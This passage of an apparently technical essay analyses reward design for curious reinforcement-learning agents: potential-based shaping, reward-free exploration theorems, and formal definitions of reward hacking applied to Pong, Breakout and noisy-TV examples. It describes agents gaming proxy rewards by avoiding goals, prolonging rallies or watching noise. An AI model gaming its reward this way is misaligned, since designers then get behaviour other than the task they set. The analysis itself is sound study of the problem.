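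The second experiment used *Mountain Car*, the task of getting a weak car out of a valley. A plain bonus for being far from the bottom taught the agent to avoid the goal, because reaching it would have ended the bonuses. A potential equal to the current distance neither helped nor hurt. When the potential was the greatest distance reached so far, smoothed over time, the agent learned to reach the goal sooner than without a bonus.

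Prediction error does not meet the conditions, because it can fall as well as rise. It is high while the agent watches a noisy TV and drops when the agent looks away, so a policy could gain by ending every episode in front of it. Lidayan and colleagues therefore split curiosity into two potentials. One is the error of a fixed model on the current state, which marks unfamiliar places. The other is the best accuracy the learning model has reached so far on a fixed set of examples, which the TV cannot keep raising.

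Lidayan and colleagues tried this in a row of eight states with a television near the start and the task reward at the far end. With enough weight on ordinary curiosity, the agent watched television and earned almost no task reward. With the converted version, it found the reward sooner than an agent without a bonus and kept collecting it. This is more a demonstration than a test, because they wrote the fixed model by hand and gave it larger errors in the half of the row that contained the reward.

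Neither theorem is useful for analyzing pure exploration. Without a task reward, every policy is equally good at the task, so a bonus cannot make the agent prefer a worse one. The theorems also concern the best policy under the combined reward, which an agent may never find.

### The price of a guarantee in *Montezuma's Revenge*

Several methods make existing bonuses harmless. The method in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) lets the agent collect its bonuses during an episode and subtracts them all at the last step. A more general version subtracts each bonus after a fixed delay. A third method gradually reduces the bonus to zero before training ends.

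Forbes and colleagues tried all three with RND in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and none did better than plain RND. They conclude that the methods do not suit hard games with long episodes. One reason, for the first method, may be the size of the subtraction it requires. With a discount factor of 0.99, the program has to subtract about 23,000 at the end of a 1,000-step episode to cancel a bonus of 1 from the start.

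Their own method adjusts the bonus only when it would otherwise change which action looks best for the task. It did better than plain RND. However, the rule requires the true value of each action for the task, and a real agent has only its own estimates, which are likely to be poor in a game where it has yet to find most of the rewards.

### Data that serve any task

The sign-reversal argument applies to a policy that is already fixed when the task arrives, but not to data. If an agent has explored the corridor from end to end, the same records show how to reach cell 10 and how to avoid it.

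Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a theorem. The agent first explores without any reward. Then someone supplies a reward function, perhaps chosen to be as awkward as possible, and the program has to compute a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best one without collecting more data. Their method has four steps:

1. For every state and every time step in the episode, the agent trains with a reward of 1 for being in that state at that time and 0 otherwise. On arrival it acts at random.
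2. The agent collects data by following a randomly chosen policy from this collection in each episode.
3. The program estimates from the data how likely each action is to lead to each state.
4. For each reward function it receives, it plans a policy using these estimates.

An agent can't collect good data on a state it can hardly ever reach, however much it explores. Jin and colleagues show that the program can ignore such states. With $S$ states and $H$ steps per episode, it ignores a state at a given step when no policy reaches it with a probability above $\epsilon/(2SH^2)$. There are at most $SH$ such cases, and each can affect at most $H$ units of later reward, so together they reduce expected total reward by at most $\epsilon/2$. This bound assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1. A designer who fears a rare disaster has to fit its penalty into that range, which makes all other rewards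 tiny and requires a much smaller $\epsilon$.

With $A$ actions, the number of episodes needed to prepare for every possible reward grows at least as fast as

$$\frac{S^2 A H^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

and their method comes close to this limit. Learning a single task with a known reward takes on the order of $SAH^2/\epsilon^2$, which is smaller by a factor of $S$. In the worst case, then, exploring first saves experience only if the designer has roughly as many tasks as the world has states. The worst case is not typical of worlds with more structure. Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, studied worlds in which a limited number of features determine both rewards and what follows each action. There, the number of features affects both kinds of learning equally, so the extra factor disappears.

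Later methods for reward-free exploration use a novelty bonus, which the original method did not. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes one by Ménard and colleagues with a bonus of $1/n$ instead of the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$. Kolter and Ng had shown that a bonus that shrinks this fast can make an agent explore too little, but in their setting the bonus competed with a task reward, which reward-free exploration does not have.

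These theorems guarantee that the agent collects useful data, but they don't guarantee anything about how it behaves while collecting the data. In the corridor with the pit, the first step of Jin and colleagues' method would train policies specifically to reach the pit. Their theorem also assumes a limited number of states, while Wagenmaker and colleagues' theorem assumes that a limited number of features determine rewards and transitions. Neither theorem covers RND or curiosity in games played from the screen.

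### *Pong* by the fidelity standard

Skalse and colleagues give the fidelity standard a precise form. They call two rewards *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

One reward gives $\pi'$ a higher return than $\pi$, and the other gives it a lower return. The pair of rewards is *unhackable* if no such policies exist, in which case raising one return can never lower the other.

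The definition requires a reward that depends only on the current state and action, but curiosity rewards change during training. One can still apply the definition by stopping training at some point, freezing the prediction model and treating its bonus as a fixed reward. The conclusion may depend on when training is stopped.

Suppose that at such a moment in *Pong*, the agent gets a bonus of 1 each time it returns the ball. The figures below are invented.

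| Policy | Result | Score difference | Returns per point | Total bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 1–21 | −20 | 0.5 | 11 |
| Prolongs rallies | 18–21 | −3 | 25 | 975 |
| Wins quickly | 21–3 | +18 | 4 | 96 |

A policy that wins quickly earns a higher score but a smaller curiosity bonus than one that prolongs rallies. The pair of rewards is therefore hackable, and the curiosity reward fails the fidelity standard.

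Almost every other reward would fail it too. Skalse and colleagues proved that if all policies count, including those that choose randomly between actions, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them rates all policies equally. If we leave out the policy that prolongs rallies and add a steady player with a score difference of +10 and a total bonus of 60, the score and the bonus agree on the order from worst to best: random, steady, quick winner. But an agent that plays like the quick winner in 70 percent of games and at random in the rest averages a score difference of 6.6 and a bonus of 70.5, so it ranks below the steady player by score and above it by bonus. Such mixtures almost always produce a disagreement somewhere, and considering only nearly optimal policies does not prevent it.

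With a limited list of policies, two different rewards can be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean three rooms, each worth 1 to its owner. A reward for cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. In *Pong*, the score and the bonus agree if the list contains only the random policy and the one that prolongs rallies, which is roughly the range the curious agent covered as it learned.

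Failing the strict test is therefore weak evidence against curiosity in particular. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward need not lead to bad behavior in practice. They point out that the definition treats two kinds of disagreement between the bonus and the task alike. If a policy does well at the task but earns little bonus, the agent will probably never discover it. A policy that earns a large bonus but does badly at the task is more worrying, because training leads the agent towards it.

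*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more lenient definition, which starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving. It considers only rewards that correlate with the true reward when the agent follows this policy. In the notation of *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), such a reward $\tilde r$ is hackable if

$$J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde r}) < J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

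where $r$ is the true reward, $\pi^*_{\tilde r}$ is the best policy for $\tilde r$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base policy. Assume that the correlation holds in *Pong* and that prolonging rallies is the best policy for the bonus. If the base policy moves at random, the bonus is acceptable, because −3 is better than −20. If the base policy is the steady player, the bonus is hackable. The choice of comparison decides the matter, much as it did when Burda and colleagues counted wins over random play.

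### *Pong* by the results standard

The results standard ignores the best policy for the bonus and considers the policy that training actually produces. In *Pong*, that policy prolonged rallies.

The curiosity reward therefore works for a designer who wants a practice partner. If the designer wants an agent that wins, curiosity does better than random play, but the optimal reward problem also compares it with the other candidate rewards, which include the score itself. Points are frequent in *Pong*, so an agent can learn directly from the score, which also gives it a reason to finish the rally. Curiosity would very probably be a worse reward than the score here, though it could be the better one in a game where points are too rare to learn from.

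Under the results standard, the same agent can therefore count as a success or a failure, depending on whether the designer wants a reward that is good enough or the best one available. That judgment also holds only for the learner, environment and length of training tested. The fidelity standard can be applied before training starts, but Skalse and colleagues showed that nearly every reward fails it.

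### Do curiosity's successes show that fidelity is unnecessary?

One argument from the experiments goes as follows:

1. Curiosity rewards fail the fidelity standard, even in games where curious agents do well.
2. In some of these games, such as *Breakout*, agents trained on curiosity alone play well by the designer's own measure.
3. If a reward can fail the standard and still produce the behavior the designer wants, a reward does not have to meet the standard.
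4. Therefore, a reward does not have to be faithful to produce good behavior.

We can safely accept the first premise because, by Skalse and colleagues' theorem, it could be false only if curiosity and the score ranked all policies identically. The second premise rests on the evidence from games, and the conclusion follows from the two premises.

A defender of fidelity can reply that the first premise is true only because the standard is so strict. In *Breakout*, breaking more bricks raises both the score and the prediction error. The two rewards may have ranked the policies that the agent tried during training in the same order, even if they ranked thousands of untried policies differently. On this view, the curiosity reward succeeded because it was faithful to the score over the policies that mattered for training.

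That may well be right, but anyone who makes this reply has conceded most of the argument. The designer would need to predict which policies training will pass through, and nobody can do this for a large neural network. The only way to find out is to train the agent and look at the results, as one would under the results standard.

The sign-reversal argument limits the conclusion more seriously. The agent that does well in *Breakout* would do equally badly if the task were to protect the bricks. Its success shows that a reward need not be faithful to the task in worlds that happen to fit the task, but it doesn't help a designer recognize such a world.

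Fidelity is also necessary for evaluation. The experimenters knew that their agents played well because they measured them by the score. Without a faithful measure, they could not have distinguished *Breakout*, which curious agents played well, from the games in which they did worse than random agents. Skalse and colleagues similarly recommend using a reward learned from human feedback to train a policy in a safe setting, then checking the policy before anyone relies on it. Checking the policy requires knowing what the designer wants, even if training it does not.

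### Do the failures with noise show that fidelity was needed?

The opposite argument starts from the noisy TV:

1. Agents with a curiosity reward can get stuck on sources of noise and neglect the task.
2. They get stuck because the reward ranks watching noise above completing the task.
3. An agent with a faithful reward would have completed the task.
4. Therefore, the reward needed to be faithful.

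Burda and colleagues built a nine-room maze that tests the third premise. Its goal reward is faithful by construction, because a policy earns more only by reaching the goal more reliably or sooner, and it does not reward watching television. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal, but agents that also had a curiosity reward usually did, and some did even with the television in the maze.

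The third premise is therefore false. A faithful reward removes the incentive to watch noise, but an agent that never encounters the reward has nothing to learn from. The combined reward ranked policies less faithfully than the goal reward did, but it produced much better ones. The successful agents also received the goal reward, so this result doesn't show that curiosity alone is enough.

Designers have to choose rewards for the agents they have. A goal reward that works only for an agent that explores well without help does not solve the problem that curiosity rewards address, even if it describes the task correctly. A defender of fidelity might blame the learning algorithm instead, because a sufficiently good explorer would have found the goal with that reward. Sorg and colleagues' conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from any other reward supports this defense.

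The second premise is also weaker than it looks, because a curiosity reward can be improved without adding the task to it. In the noisy puzzle worlds that Joseph and colleagues built, agents rewarded for disagreement between models kept completing the task by chance, while agents with most other bonuses almost stopped completing it. None of these rewards referred to the task, but the successful ones were small for events that nobody can learn to predict. The bonus theorem of Lidayan and colleagues has a similar implication for rewards that include the task. A bonus may rank policies wrongly for much of training, provided that its influence eventually runs out.

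A better version of the argument is that a reward should be both faithful and frequent enough to learn from. Potential-based shaping makes this possible. Klassen notes that learning becomes easy if each state's potential equals the best return available from it, and that even a rough estimate can help. Ng and colleagues used such an estimate in a grid where moves succeed about 80 percent of the time, setting the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In the nine-room maze, a potential based on the walking distance to the goal would guide the agent at every step and give it no lasting reason to watch the television. But the designer would have to know where the goal is and how the rooms connect, and curiosity is most useful when the designer does not know these things.
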